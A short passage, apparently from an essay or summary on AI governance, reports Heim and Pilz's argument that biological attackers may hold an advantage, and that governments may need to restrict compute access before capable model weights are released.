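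Heim and Pilz warn that in biology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a much better model cannot protect people from someone using a worse one. They want governments to act early on such capabilities and, if necessary, restrict access to compute enough to delay their spread substantially. This restriction would have to come before anyone releases the weights of a suitable model, because after that an attacker would not need to train one.
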